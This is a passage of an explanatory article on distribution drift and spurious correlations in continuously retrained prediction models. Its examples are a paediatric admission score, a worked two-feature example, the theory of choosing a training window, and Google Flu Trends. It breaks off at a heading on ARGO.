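# Distribution Drift in Continuously Retrained Decision Systems: Why Spurious Correlations Appear and Disappear

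## How deployed models are retrained and how their data change

A prediction model takes recorded facts about a case and returns the probability of some outcome. It is deployed once people use those probabilities to make decisions, such as which loan to grant or which patient a doctor should see first. The owners of deployed models often retrain them, or fit them again on data that include newer records, because patients, borrowers and record-keeping habits change, and a model fitted to old records slowly goes out of date. Retraining also carries a risk, because a few months of new records can contain a pattern that predicts the outcome well for a while and then fails, and the refitted model will include that pattern.

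The running example here is a hospital risk score that Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built for Perth Children's Hospital in Australia and described in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*. When a child arrives, a triage nurse records the complaint and an urgency grade from 1 to 5, and the hospital's computer adds the child's age, the time of arrival and any earlier visits. The model uses these inputs to compute the probability that the child will need a bed. If three waiting children have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the hospital should expect to fill 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.2 beds. The team ran the model on 409,307 past visits in date order, as if it had been live. Nobody at the hospital acted on its output, so the study measures how good the predictions were, but not whether they would have helped anyone.

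### How to tell whether a model still works

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give scores of 0.7 and 0.4 to two children who are later admitted to hospital, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two who go home. The admitted child has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of an admitted child with a discharged one (all except 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.75.

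Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the score gives 100 children a probability of 0.2 and 20 of them need a bed, it is well calibrated at that level. If 35 need one, it underpredicts. Calibration can change while the ranking stays the same. Halving every probability keeps the children in the same order, so the AUROC does not change, but the bed forecast for the three children above drops from 1.2 to 0.6.

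The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a model flags as positive, and it depends on the cutoff chosen for flagging a case. If 900 children go home and the model had flagged 45 of them, the rate is 5%. The Perth model, which was retrained weekly, had a rate of about 5.3%, but the cutoff that kept the rate this low also meant that the model flagged only 45% of the children who needed a bed.

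### Why owners retrain, and what they have to choose

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes how medical scores go out of date when nobody maintains them. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, was soon outdated because patients' results after surgery improved so fast, but its successor appeared only in 2012, some 13 years after the original. QRISK, a British score for heart disease and stroke, is updated every year. Most scores are closer to EuroSCORE than to QRISK in how they are maintained.

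The decay shows up mainly in calibration. Williams and colleagues fitted one version of the Perth model once and never retrained it. Its AUROC fell only from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but its average daily bed error, the gap between the summed probabilities and the day's actual admissions, rose from 2.73 beds to 10.6 in a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. Weekly retraining brought the error down to about 1.8 beds by 2024. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a cardiovascular model increasingly overpredicts at later dates, in line with a falling rate of the disease in UK primary care. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) lists the usual causes of such calibration drift as changes in patients, disease frequency, measurement methods and clinical routines. It adds that clinicians may change their behaviour in response to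 the model itself, which is one form of feedback loop.

An owner who decides to retrain must settle how often. This is the easiest choice to study, because a team can replay the past at several speeds. Williams and colleagues tried ten schedules, including never, and averaged over five simulated years:

| Retraining schedule | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
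| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining, but bed error was significantly worse at intervals of two months or more. AUROC barely differed between these schedules. The data come from one hospital and span the COVID-19 pandemic, so the one-month threshold may not apply elsewhere.

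The training window, the span of past data used in one retraining, is harder to choose. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of loan defaults, uses a rolling three-year window, so loans issued from 2012 to 2014 train the model for 2015. Other teams keep the full history. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more common over a five-year window, the fitted model will match the middle of the window rather than its end. If the rate rises from 10% to 20%, the model will predict about 15% when the true rate is already 20%. A long window can also make change harder to see, because it may blend distributions that would look distinct in smaller windows, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes.

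Short windows, by contrast, contain too few cases. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, predicted death within a year of a lung transplant in the United States. Each quarter supplied about 456 patients and 60 deaths. When they refitted all 15 coefficients of the model on the newest quarter alone, its AUROC over the following quarters was 0.570, worse than the 0.603 of the model they never updated. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.021, so the predicted differences in risk between patients corresponded to almost no actual difference. Sixty deaths are too few to estimate 15 coefficients reliably. With a window of eight quarters, the AUROC rose to 0.602 and the slope to 0.761.

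The study also tested recalibration, a much more modest change that re-estimates a single number to correct only the overall level of risk, leaving the model's ranking logic alone. It worked about equally well with any window (AUROC between 0.605 and 0.608). "Retraining" therefore covers a range of interventions, and the lightest one was hard to beat in this study.

Teams also choose between retraining a model from scratch and updating it incrementally. The choice may matter little for average accuracy, but it can change which people the model ranks highest. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared the two methods after a model for emergency visits gained laboratory results, which only some patients have. Both versions were trained on the new data. After full retraining, the 20% of visits with the highest scores included 18.8% of the admitted patients without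 laboratory results, compared with 4.2% after an incremental update. For admitted patients with results, the incremental update did better by 4.1 percentage points.

Owners cannot retrain a model on outcomes that have not happened yet. In an emergency department, outcomes are known within hours or days, but one-year survival takes a year to observe. In the transplant study, Schnellinger and colleagues fitted a model on the patients of one quarter and tested it on the patients of the next. Nobody could have known before January 2011 whether a patient who received a lung in January 2010 would survive the year, so no hospital could have followed that schedule live, and the reported gains from quarterly updating are probably too optimistic. The delay also makes some changes slower to detect. In a test in *What Changed?* (2026), a detection method needed 1,300 cases to detect a change in how outcomes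 depended on the inputs. It needed 2,300 when each outcome arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when the lag was 2,000 cases. Changes in the inputs alone took no longer to detect, because detecting them requires no outcomes.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Write x for the inputs (everything the triage computer holds about a child) and y for the outcome (1 if the child needs a bed, 0 if not). The joint distribution p(x,y) says how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and there are two ways to factor it:

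p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

p(x) is the frequency of the inputs, p(y) the frequency of the outcome, p(y|x) the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and p(x|y) the frequency of the inputs among cases with a given outcome. Distribution drift, which many sources call dataset shift, is any change over time in p(x,y). Its simplest forms are named after the factors of p(x,y), and *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) describes them in these terms.

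In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. In Perth, 23.5% of infants under one were admitted, against 18.2% of children aged five to nine. If a department saw only these two groups, in equal numbers, and a new housing estate for young families then raised infants to 80% of visits, the overall admission rate would rise from 20.9% to 22.4% although no child's own risk had changed. A model that uses age correctly needs no correction. The shift will make a model's predictions worse only if its training data included few infants and it fitted them badly.

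In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the outcome is influenza, and 80% of children with influenza have a fever, compared with 20% of other children. If 10% of arrivals have influenza, a child with a fever has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. If 30% of arrivals have it in an epidemic week and the fever rates stay the same, that probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. A model trained in the quiet season will badly underpredict influenza. Recalibrating the model's overall level is enough to fix this, because the odds of influenza have risen by the same factor for every child, with or without a fever.

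Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Suppose the hospital opens a short-stay ward and doctors begin to keep children with mild asthma whom they used to send home. A child with the same triage record might have had a probability of 0.1 last year and 0.4 this year, while the probabilities for broken arms stayed the same. Because the change affects only some patients, correcting the overall level of the predictions would not fix the model.

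These categories overlap. The influenza example also changes p(y|x), so label shift usually counts as an especially orderly kind of concept drift. Holzinger and Colletti add that the forms usually occur together in practice, and the Perth data support this. From January 2022, around Western Australia's largest COVID-19 wave, Williams and colleagues could train a second model to tell new visits from those of the first year with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the inputs had changed a great deal. The relation between admission and inputs such as triage priority had also changed. The terms themselves are used inconsistently. Williams and colleagues apply "concept drift" to any decay in a model's performance, while *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls a change in p(y|x) "real" drift and a change in p(x) alone "virtual" drift.

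### Where the subject comes from

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on data streams, where a learner must keep up with cases that arrive one after another. *Beyond Incremental Processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) describes the basic difficulty of deciding whether a failed prediction is noise or the start of a drift. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes a program that keeps a window of recent examples it still treats as reliable, and stores old rules to reuse if earlier conditions return. By the time Gama et al. (2013) surveyed the field, there were many algorithms for updating a model while it runs.

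In the workshop paper *Machine Learning* (2014), Sculley, Davydov and colleagues at Google applied the term technical debt to the maintenance of machine learning systems. In software engineering, the term means the later work that a quick solution creates. The longer *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, summarizes the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. A cutoff set by hand for the old version may then be wrong for the new one, and the same patient may get a different answer after an update, which is a failure of repeatability. Sculley and colleagues also noticed that when two inputs are strongly correlated and one is more directly causal, many learning methods credit both equally or even pick the non-causal one, so the model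 works only as long as the correlation holds.

### What makes a correlation spurious

A spurious correlation is an association that predicts the outcome in the training data but depends on circumstances that can change without the outcome's causes changing. Let y be the outcome, c its causes, and a an input spuriously correlated with y. In the training window, p(y|a) differs from p(y), so a helps predict y. That difference can shrink, disappear or reverse even if p(c) and p(y|c) do not change.

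Chance is one source of such associations. If a model has 200 inputs unrelated to admission and each is tested at the usual 5% level, ten will look informative on average. In the next window, a different ten will. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists this sampling noise among the causes of spurious correlations. The noise is worst where retraining uses the least data.

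Another source of spurious correlations is a common cause whose influence varies. For example, a winter virus fills a hospital's waiting room and also makes some children ill enough to be admitted, so a crowded waiting room predicts admission. If a clinic next door starts taking the mild cases, the virus still causes as many admissions but no longer crowds the waiting room, so the correlation disappears.

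Associations also arise from the way people select or record cases. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, recount a well-known example in which a model for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so the token was a good predictor of pneumonia even though it had nothing to do with the patients' lungs.

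Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by chance or from a third variable. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them closely, and found that machine learning has drifted away from this definition. Some researchers mean that the input is irrelevant to the task, which depends heavily on how the task is framed. For example, one picture in a standard image collection shows an angler holding a fish. The only correct label is "tench", so the angler counts as irrelevant because the list of labels has no entry for him. Other researchers mean that the correlation will not hold on new data. Bell and Wang also found two more senses, that a human would not use the correlation and that using it does harm. Ye and colleagues start with the statistical definition but say these correlations are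 called spurious because they tend to change when the data shift.

The senses are distinct. Tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. A statistician would call their correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang observe that it is stable and that a model could predict tides from moonlight reasonably well. Conversely, a causal relation can change. Vaccination prevents infection, but it will prevent fewer infections if the virus mutates. Jenkins and colleagues give vaccination, immunity and mutation as reasons why COVID-19 models would need quick updates. A model that relied on vaccination status would become less accurate through concept drift, even though vaccination status is not a spurious input.

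For a model that its owners retrain, reliability seems the right test of whether a correlation is spurious, since the practical question is whether the correlation will hold until the next update. But Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to survive every possible future distribution, every correlation would be spurious. The test is therefore restricted to failures that come from circumstances and leave the outcome's causes unchanged.

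A model that is highly accurate on recent data can still lose accuracy quickly. Holzinger and Colletti trained many kinds of model on increasingly long periods of historical data and tested each on later periods. They used product reviews, scientific abstracts and 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, in which hairstyles and clothing change over the decades. The models that were most accurate within their own period tended to lose accuracy fastest afterwards, because the sharp, local features that made them accurate were often the ones that changed most.

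## A worked example: a correlation that lasts two quarters

This example, which can be worked out by hand, shows how retraining can produce a model that is very accurate now and wrong a few months later. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether an arriving patient will need a bed, and half of its patients do. The model has two yes-or-no inputs. Feature S is a clinical sign that matches the outcome (yes for a patient who needs a bed, no for one who does not) 75% of the time in every quarter. Feature T is whether the patient came in by the east door. Normally the door has nothing to do with illness, so T matches the outcome 50% of the time. In quarters 3 and 4, building work sends ambulances to the east door and most other patients to the west door, so T matches 90% of the time. The work then ends, and T returns to 50% in quarters 5 and 6.

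Three assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The match rates are the same for patients who need a bed and patients who do not. Among patients with the same outcome, S and T are independent. Each quarter has enough patients that the match rates in the records equal the true ones.

### How the model weights the two features

Let q be a feature's match rate in the training window. Before the model uses either feature, the odds that a patient needs a bed are 1 to 1. A yes on the feature occurs in a share q of the patients who need a bed and a share 1−q of those who do not, so it multiplies the odds by q/(1−q). A no divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

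log odds of needing a bed = ± log(q_S/(1−q_S)) ± log(q_T/(1−q_T))

Each sign is plus for a yes and minus for a no, and the best classifier predicts a bed when the sum is positive. The weight of S is always log 3, or 1.10. The weight of T is log 1 = 0 if T matched 50% of the time in the training window, and log 9 = 2.20 if it matched 90%. When the features disagree, the sum takes the sign of the feature with the larger weight, which is the one with the higher match rate in the training window. The model's yes-or-no predictions are therefore always the same as that feature's values.

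The table compares two ways of retraining at the end of every quarter, on the last quarter only and on the full history.

| Quarter | T's match rate | T's rate in the last quarter's data | Accuracy, last quarter only | T's average in the full history | Accuracy, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 63.3% | 75% |
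| 5 | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 66% | 75% |

T's average over the full history never exceeds 75%, so the model trained on the full history keeps giving the same answers as S. Over the five quarters, the model trained on the short window averages 73%, compared with 75% for the full-history model.

The models' probabilities are also wrong in quarter 5. The short-window model assigns its answer a probability of 96% when S and T agree and 75% when they disagree, but its answers are right 75% and 25% of the time. Even the full-history model is miscalibrated, because it still gives T some weight. Its answers are right 75% of the time in both situations, but it assigns them a probability of 87.5% when the features agree and 56% when they disagree.

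Whether T is spurious depends on both the training period and the period of use, as in the formal definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). T is spurious for a model trained on quarter 4 and used in quarter 5, but not for one trained on quarter 3 and used in quarter 4.

### Short and long training windows

A model that the hospital fits once, on quarter 1, and never retrains always scores 75%. Compared with that model, the short window gains 15 points in every quarter in which T works except the first, when its model still comes from older data. It loses 25 points once, in the first quarter after T stops working. If T works for n quarters, the net gain is 15(n−1) − 25 points, which is −10 for two quarters and +5 for three, so T must last at least three quarters for the gain to exceed the loss.

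At the end of quarter 3, nobody can determine n from the data. Let p be the chance that T will still work next quarter. Using T gives an expected accuracy of 0.9p + 0.5(1−p), which exceeds 0.75 only if p exceeds 0.625. The quarter 3 records show how well T worked that quarter, but p depends on the builders' schedule.

A long window can do worse than a short one. If T matched 50% of the time for m quarters and then 90% for n quarters, its average would pass 75% once 15n was greater than 25m. Here m is 2, so the full-history model would switch to T after four quarters of building work. If the work lasted eight quarters, the model would gain 15 points in each of the last four, or 60 in total. It would then lose 75 points by using T for three quarters after the work ended, because T's average would still be 82%, 79% and 77%. The short window would gain 105 points and lose 25.

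Medium windows do worst in the original six quarters. With a window of two quarters, T's average is only 70% when the hospital fits the model for quarter 4, so the model doesn't use T and accuracy doesn't improve. The average is 90% for quarter 5, so the model uses T and accuracy falls by the full amount. Mean accuracy is 70%. With a window of three quarters, mean accuracy is even lower, at 65%, because T's average is 76.7% for both quarter 5 and quarter 6, so the model uses T in both. With a window of four quarters, accuracy is 75% throughout.

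The example leaves out sampling noise, which made the shortest window do so badly in the lung transplant study. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) shows the benefit of a longer window when a change is permanent. After the change, a model with a window of 2,000 cases adapted more slowly than one with 100 cases but ended up more accurate. The final system combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 cases.

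### Why a test set from the same quarter misses the problem

A common way to test a new model before using it is to set aside a random fifth of the hospital's records, fit the model on the rest and score it on the part set aside. At the end of quarter 4, the model that uses T scores 90% on this test and the one that uses S scores 75%, although the model that uses T is about to fail. The 90% is correct for quarter 4, but the test patients came through the same doors during the same building work as the training patients, so both sets contain the same correlation. A larger test set would make the 90% more precise, but it would still contain that correlation.

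Testing on quarter 5 would reveal the failure, since the new model scores 50% there, but those records do not exist yet. The hospital could instead fit a model on quarter 3 and test it on quarter 4. Both quarters fall within the building work, however, so the score is again 90%. A later test set helps only if the correlation has ended by the time the test data begin.

Testing the new model on several past quarters separately is more informative. The model that uses T scores 50%, 50%, 90% and 90% on quarters 1 to 4, and the one that uses S scores 75% on each, so the hospital can see that the new model's advantage is only two quarters old. A pooled score of 70% would correctly rank T below S but hide this pattern. Someone still has to find out what changed in quarter 3, because a lasting improvement, such as a new blood test that began that quarter, would produce the same four scores.

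### What theory says about the window

The theory starts from a trade-off between bias and noise. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study how to estimate a model's current error by averaging over the last k periods. If the true error changes by at most Δ per period and each period supplies one case, then the estimate is off by at most about

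(k−1)Δ + √(1/k)

up to a logarithmic factor. The first term is the bias from old data and grows with k. The second is the noise and shrinks with k. The best k is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if the world changes ten times more slowly, the window should be about 4.6 times as long. This formula needs a limit on the speed of change, and T has no useful one, since it jumps by 40 points at once and then stays put.

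Han and colleagues also give a method that works when Δ is unknown. It compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter windows, counts any difference too large for noise to explain as bias, and picks the window with the smallest sum of bias and noise. If a sudden change happened K periods ago and nothing has changed since, the method does nearly as well as someone who knew K. It assumes independent cases and a bounded loss, but nothing about how fast the world changes. The same procedure can compare two models. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) applies a similar idea to financial returns, with candidate windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 months as well as the full history.

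Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, reach a similar guarantee with wavelets, which split a series into changes at different time scales so that small changes can be dropped as noise. Their method needs no prior knowledge of the speed of change either. They also prove that, with unlimited data, upper and lower bounds on a model's loss never fall as the share of training data from a different distribution grows. The full-history model is an example in quarter 4, when its old records made it 15 points worse.

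All of these guarantees are about present performance. At the end of quarter 4, a perfect estimate of that performance would be 90% for the model that uses T.

Predicting the next period requires an assumption about how the future resembles the past. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, use every past period but give each its own weight β_k. They imagine that in each period a random factor W makes every kind of case somewhat more or less common. If all periods have the same number of cases, the expected excess error in the next period is proportional to

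E[(W_next − Σ β_k W_k)²] + r Σ β_k²

The first term measures how badly the weighted past represents the next period. The second is sampling noise, and r is larger when periods contain fewer cases. Several common weighting schemes are special cases. If noise dominates, pooling all the data equally is best. If shifts dominate and each period depends on the past only through the one before it, with correlation φ, the best weighting puts a share φ on the latest period and spreads the rest evenly. A slightly more complex pattern of dependence gives weights that decline exponentially with age.

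Exponential weights would not solve the hospital's problem. If the weight halves with each quarter of age, T's weighted average is 73% when the hospital fits the quarter 4 model and 82% when it fits the quarter 5 model, so the hospital still misses the gain and takes the loss, as it does with the two-quarter window.

Jeong and colleagues assume that the world keeps changing in the same way, whether quickly or slowly. The shifts must come from many small, unpredictable causes, and the similarity of two periods must depend only on how far apart they are. Anyone using the method must first deal with trends, seasons and identifiable structural changes, such as the building work. Within those limits the method works fairly well. On the American school portraits, with training data from before 1970 and test data from after, it raised average accuracy for ten of eleven training methods, including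 from 80.9% to 84.0% for ordinary training. In forecasts of the volatility of 15 stock indices, it beat equal weighting and a ten-week window but did no better than plain exponential weighting.

### When to retrain

Retraining also costs money and staff time, so an owner may want to skip some updates. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over H periods as

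α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in the H periods)

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If one extra period of newer training data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule contains at most H − √(α/L) retrainings. In the hospital example L is 0.25, the difference between the two models in quarter 5. With α = 1 and the five quarters from 2 to 6, the limit is 5 − 2 = 3 retrainings. The best number with a one-quarter window is actually zero, so the bound is loose here. It is most useful when it falls below one, because then retraining cannot pay.

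Regol and colleagues choose the retraining dates with a simple regression that forecasts each model's error from the period it was trained on, the period it will be used in, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted. They retrain if a cautious estimate of the total cost (its 95th percentile) is lower with retraining than without. This method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and a rival method did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On electricity prices, it retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost of retraining was low, compared with 5.6 times under perfect foresight. When the cost was high, it retrained 0.1 times on average, compared with none under perfect foresight.

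The method doesn't assume a limit on how fast the world changes, but it does assume that past performance helps predict future performance. At the end of quarter 4, the hospital's record would show older models scoring 75% and the newest scoring 90%. A forecast based on that record would favour retraining, since no model has failed yet.

*Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) examines how to spend a limited training budget after a sudden change in the world. The best schedule depends on how much longer the new state is expected to last. If this expected remaining time falls as the state gets older, as it would for building work with a planned end, the model's owner should train at full effort immediately. If it rises, as with new technologies that become more established the longer they survive, the owner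 should wait first to avoid spending the budget on states that vanish quickly. In a simulation, training immediately cut the average loss by up to 71.8% compared with spending the same budget at a steady rate. The result requires that changes are sudden, that the durations of the states are independent draws from one distribution, and that data from the new state are available at once.

Simulations suggest that retraining on a fixed schedule works well when changes last. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed schedule with two policies that retrain when errors appear to rise, using models that stay fixed between retrainings. After a sudden, permanent change, the schedule reached 70.3% accuracy and the other two about 61% to 62%. When the relation alternated between two states every 1,000 cases, the schedule reached 56.0% and the other two 60.1% and 57.8%, though these differences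 may be due to chance. All labels arrived immediately, which favours every policy that retrains.

Dasari also varied the delay between starting a retraining and using the new model. The longer delay lowered the schedule's performance by less than one point after lasting changes but by 4.9 points when the relation alternated. The hospital example shows why. If fitting, checking and installing a model takes an extra quarter, the model from quarter 3 comes into use in quarter 5 and the one from quarter 4 in quarter 6, so the hospital gets 50% twice and never gets the 90%.

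### Measuring how far a model lags behind

After T fails, the short-window model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Part of that fall was unavoidable, because no model could have done better than 75% in quarter 5. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) separates this part from the loss caused by an outdated model. It divides A(t,τ), the accuracy in period τ of a model trained on period t, by A(τ,τ), the accuracy of a model trained on period τ itself. For the quarter 4 model in quarter 5, the ratio is 50/75, or 0.67. Of the 40 points lost, 15 come from the world becoming harder to predict and 25 from the model being out of date.

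Their stability horizon is the largest number of periods ahead at which this ratio reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the horizon is zero quarters for the model from quarter 4 and one for the model from quarter 3. The model from quarter 2 stays above the threshold through quarter 6, although it was the less accurate choice in quarter 4. A second measure, the adaptation score, divides a model's average accuracy over the next few periods by the average accuracy of the models trained on those periods. Over the next three quarters, the score is 0.88 for the model from quarter 2 and 0.79 for the model from quarter 3.

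One system that Iovine and colleagues tested on the school portraits was about 99% accurate within its own period, around 1970, and only 77% accurate on later ones, but its adaptation score was near 90%. Much of the apparent decay occurred because later portraits were harder to classify. The measures assume no particular speed of change, but they require outcomes from the later periods. The hospital can therefore use them to find out how long its past models lasted, but not whether T will still work next quarter.

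## Tracking influenza from web searches

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008, estimated the level of influenza in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. It picked its features from a pool of about 50 million, whereas the hospital in the worked example had only one misleading feature to deal with.

The service was attractive because search counts are available almost at once, while official figures come out one to two weeks late. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, produces those figures by gathering weekly reports from thousands of healthcare providers and calculating the share of visits for flu-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat).

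Google's engineers had weekly counts for the 50 million most common searches and 1,152 data points from the CDC. They ranked the search terms by how closely each had followed the CDC figures since 2003, kept the top 45, and used them to calculate the share of all searches that were flu-related. From that share, they used a simple regression to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Some of the closest matches had nothing to do with illness, such as searches about high school basketball, and the engineers removed those by hand.

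The team also tested the model on a season they had left out of the fitting. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that it did about as well on that season as on the others, which the team took as a sign that it was not overfitted. But the held-out season was an ordinary winter epidemic like the rest, so this test had the same weakness as the hospital's test set from quarter 4.

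### What went wrong

In spring 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual season, and the model missed it. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits that spring, while the model estimated 1.5%. The model picked up only 3% of the illness above the normal level for the time of year. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's estimate for the state was 1.4%.

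Google released a revised model in September 2009, with about 160 search terms and training data that included the spring wave. Its correlation with the CDC figures over that wave was 0.95, compared with 0.29 for the original. This comparison favors the revised model because it had been fitted to data from those weeks. The second wave, from August to December, is a better test because most of it came after the training data ended. The revised model's typical error in that wave was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the original, so this retraining clearly helped.

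Google planned to update the model every year but did not revise the US model again until August 2013. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in 2012–13 they were more than double the true share of visits. Olson and colleagues reported an estimate of 10.6% at that winter's peak, compared with the CDC's figure of 6.1%.

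Lazer and colleagues also compared Google Flu Trends with a simple forecast based on the time of year and CDC figures that were a few weeks old. The simple forecast had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain information that the CDC figures lacked.

### How large a correlation chance can produce

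Part of the trouble lay in the size of the pool. Take a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. In a sample of n independent records, its correlation with the outcome will not be exactly zero, but will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. It has a probability of only about 0.0007 of landing more than 3.4 standard deviations from zero. Among 1,000 such features, however, 0.7 of them will land that far out on average, and the chance that at least one does is about even. The largest correlation among the 1,000 will therefore typically be about

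3.4/√n

which is 0.24 with 200 records and 0.024 with 20,000. A hundred times more data makes the best accidental match ten times weaker.

Combining features can produce a spurious correlation larger than 0.24. If someone fits a model to the ten best of the 1,000 features, its predictions will have a correlation of about 0.55 with the outcome in the 200 records used for fitting. With 20,000 records, the correlation would be about 0.065. In both cases, it would be zero on new records.

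For a pool of 50 million, the multiplier rises from 3.4 to only about 5.7. If the 1,152 records were independent, the best accidental match would have a correlation of about 0.17, far too weak to explain how basketball searches got near the top of the list. But weekly flu figures are not independent. Each week's level is close to the previous week's, and neighbouring regions rise and fall together, so the 1,152 points, which came from about four winters, held much less information than the same number of independent records. If they held only as much information as 20 independent records, the best of 50 million irrelevant series would have a correlation of about 0.92. (This figure comes from the exact distribution because the simple formula breaks down in samples this small.) Nobody knows the right number to use in place of 20, but the calculation shows that chance can fill a model with irrelevant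 searches even when the dataset has many records.

### Winter as a common cause

Basketball searches probably correlate with influenza more because of the season than by chance. Americans play basketball and catch influenza mostly in winter, so the two rise and fall together every year. Suppose flu-like illness averages 4% of visits in the cold half of the year and 1% in the warm half, and varies randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that basketball searches, suitably scaled, have the same averages and standard deviation, but that their random variation is independent of the illness rate's. The two are then uncorrelated within each half of the year, but their correlation over the whole year is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69, because the seasonal difference accounts for 2.25 of the total variance of 3.25 in each series.

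Adding data from another ten ordinary winters would leave this correlation at 0.69. The correlation also passes any test on a held-out winter, and fails only when influenza arrives at a different time of year, as it did in 2009. Lazer and colleagues called the first version of the system "part flu detector, part winter detector".

Removing suspicious terms by hand catches only the ones that look absurd. In the original model, 48% of the search volume came from sensible-looking searches about complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia (including the misspelling "pnumonia"). Cook and colleagues show that during the pandemic, searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the model's predictions, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures. The season may not fully explain this difference, since the new virus also caused somewhat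 different complications and people may describe a summer illness in different words.

A later experiment by Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) gives cleaner evidence. In *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, they used a public Google tool to find the 100 search terms that best matched the CDC's influenza figures up to March 2009. About 18 had nothing to do with illness, including "college basketball standings", "march vacation" and "aloha ski". When they repeated the search with data up to May 2010, which included the pandemic, none of those terms remained. The pandemic came at an unusual time of year, so it separated influenza from the season, which more ordinary winters could not have done.

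### Changes in how people search

The overestimates after 2011 probably have another cause, concept drift: the same volume of searches corresponded to less influenza than before. The usual explanation at the time was that alarming press coverage in the winter of 2012–13 made healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but point out that the estimates had been too high for more than two years and that the model had performed reasonably well during earlier media panics.

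"The Parable of Google Flu" suggests that Google's changes to its own search engine may have contributed to the errors of Google Flu Trends. In June 2011 the company began to suggest additional search terms, so someone who looked up the flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it began to return possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough", which may have led more people to look up the difference between a cold and the flu. Searches for flu treatments and for the difference between a cold and the flu both closely tracked the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 original search terms and outsiders could not rebuild the model.

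If this account is right, a larger sample or a more careful choice of terms in 2009 would not have prevented the overestimates, because the terms were good when the engineers chose them. Detecting the shift in their relation to influenza required data from after the changes, which the CDC published every week.

### ARGO, a model refitted every week

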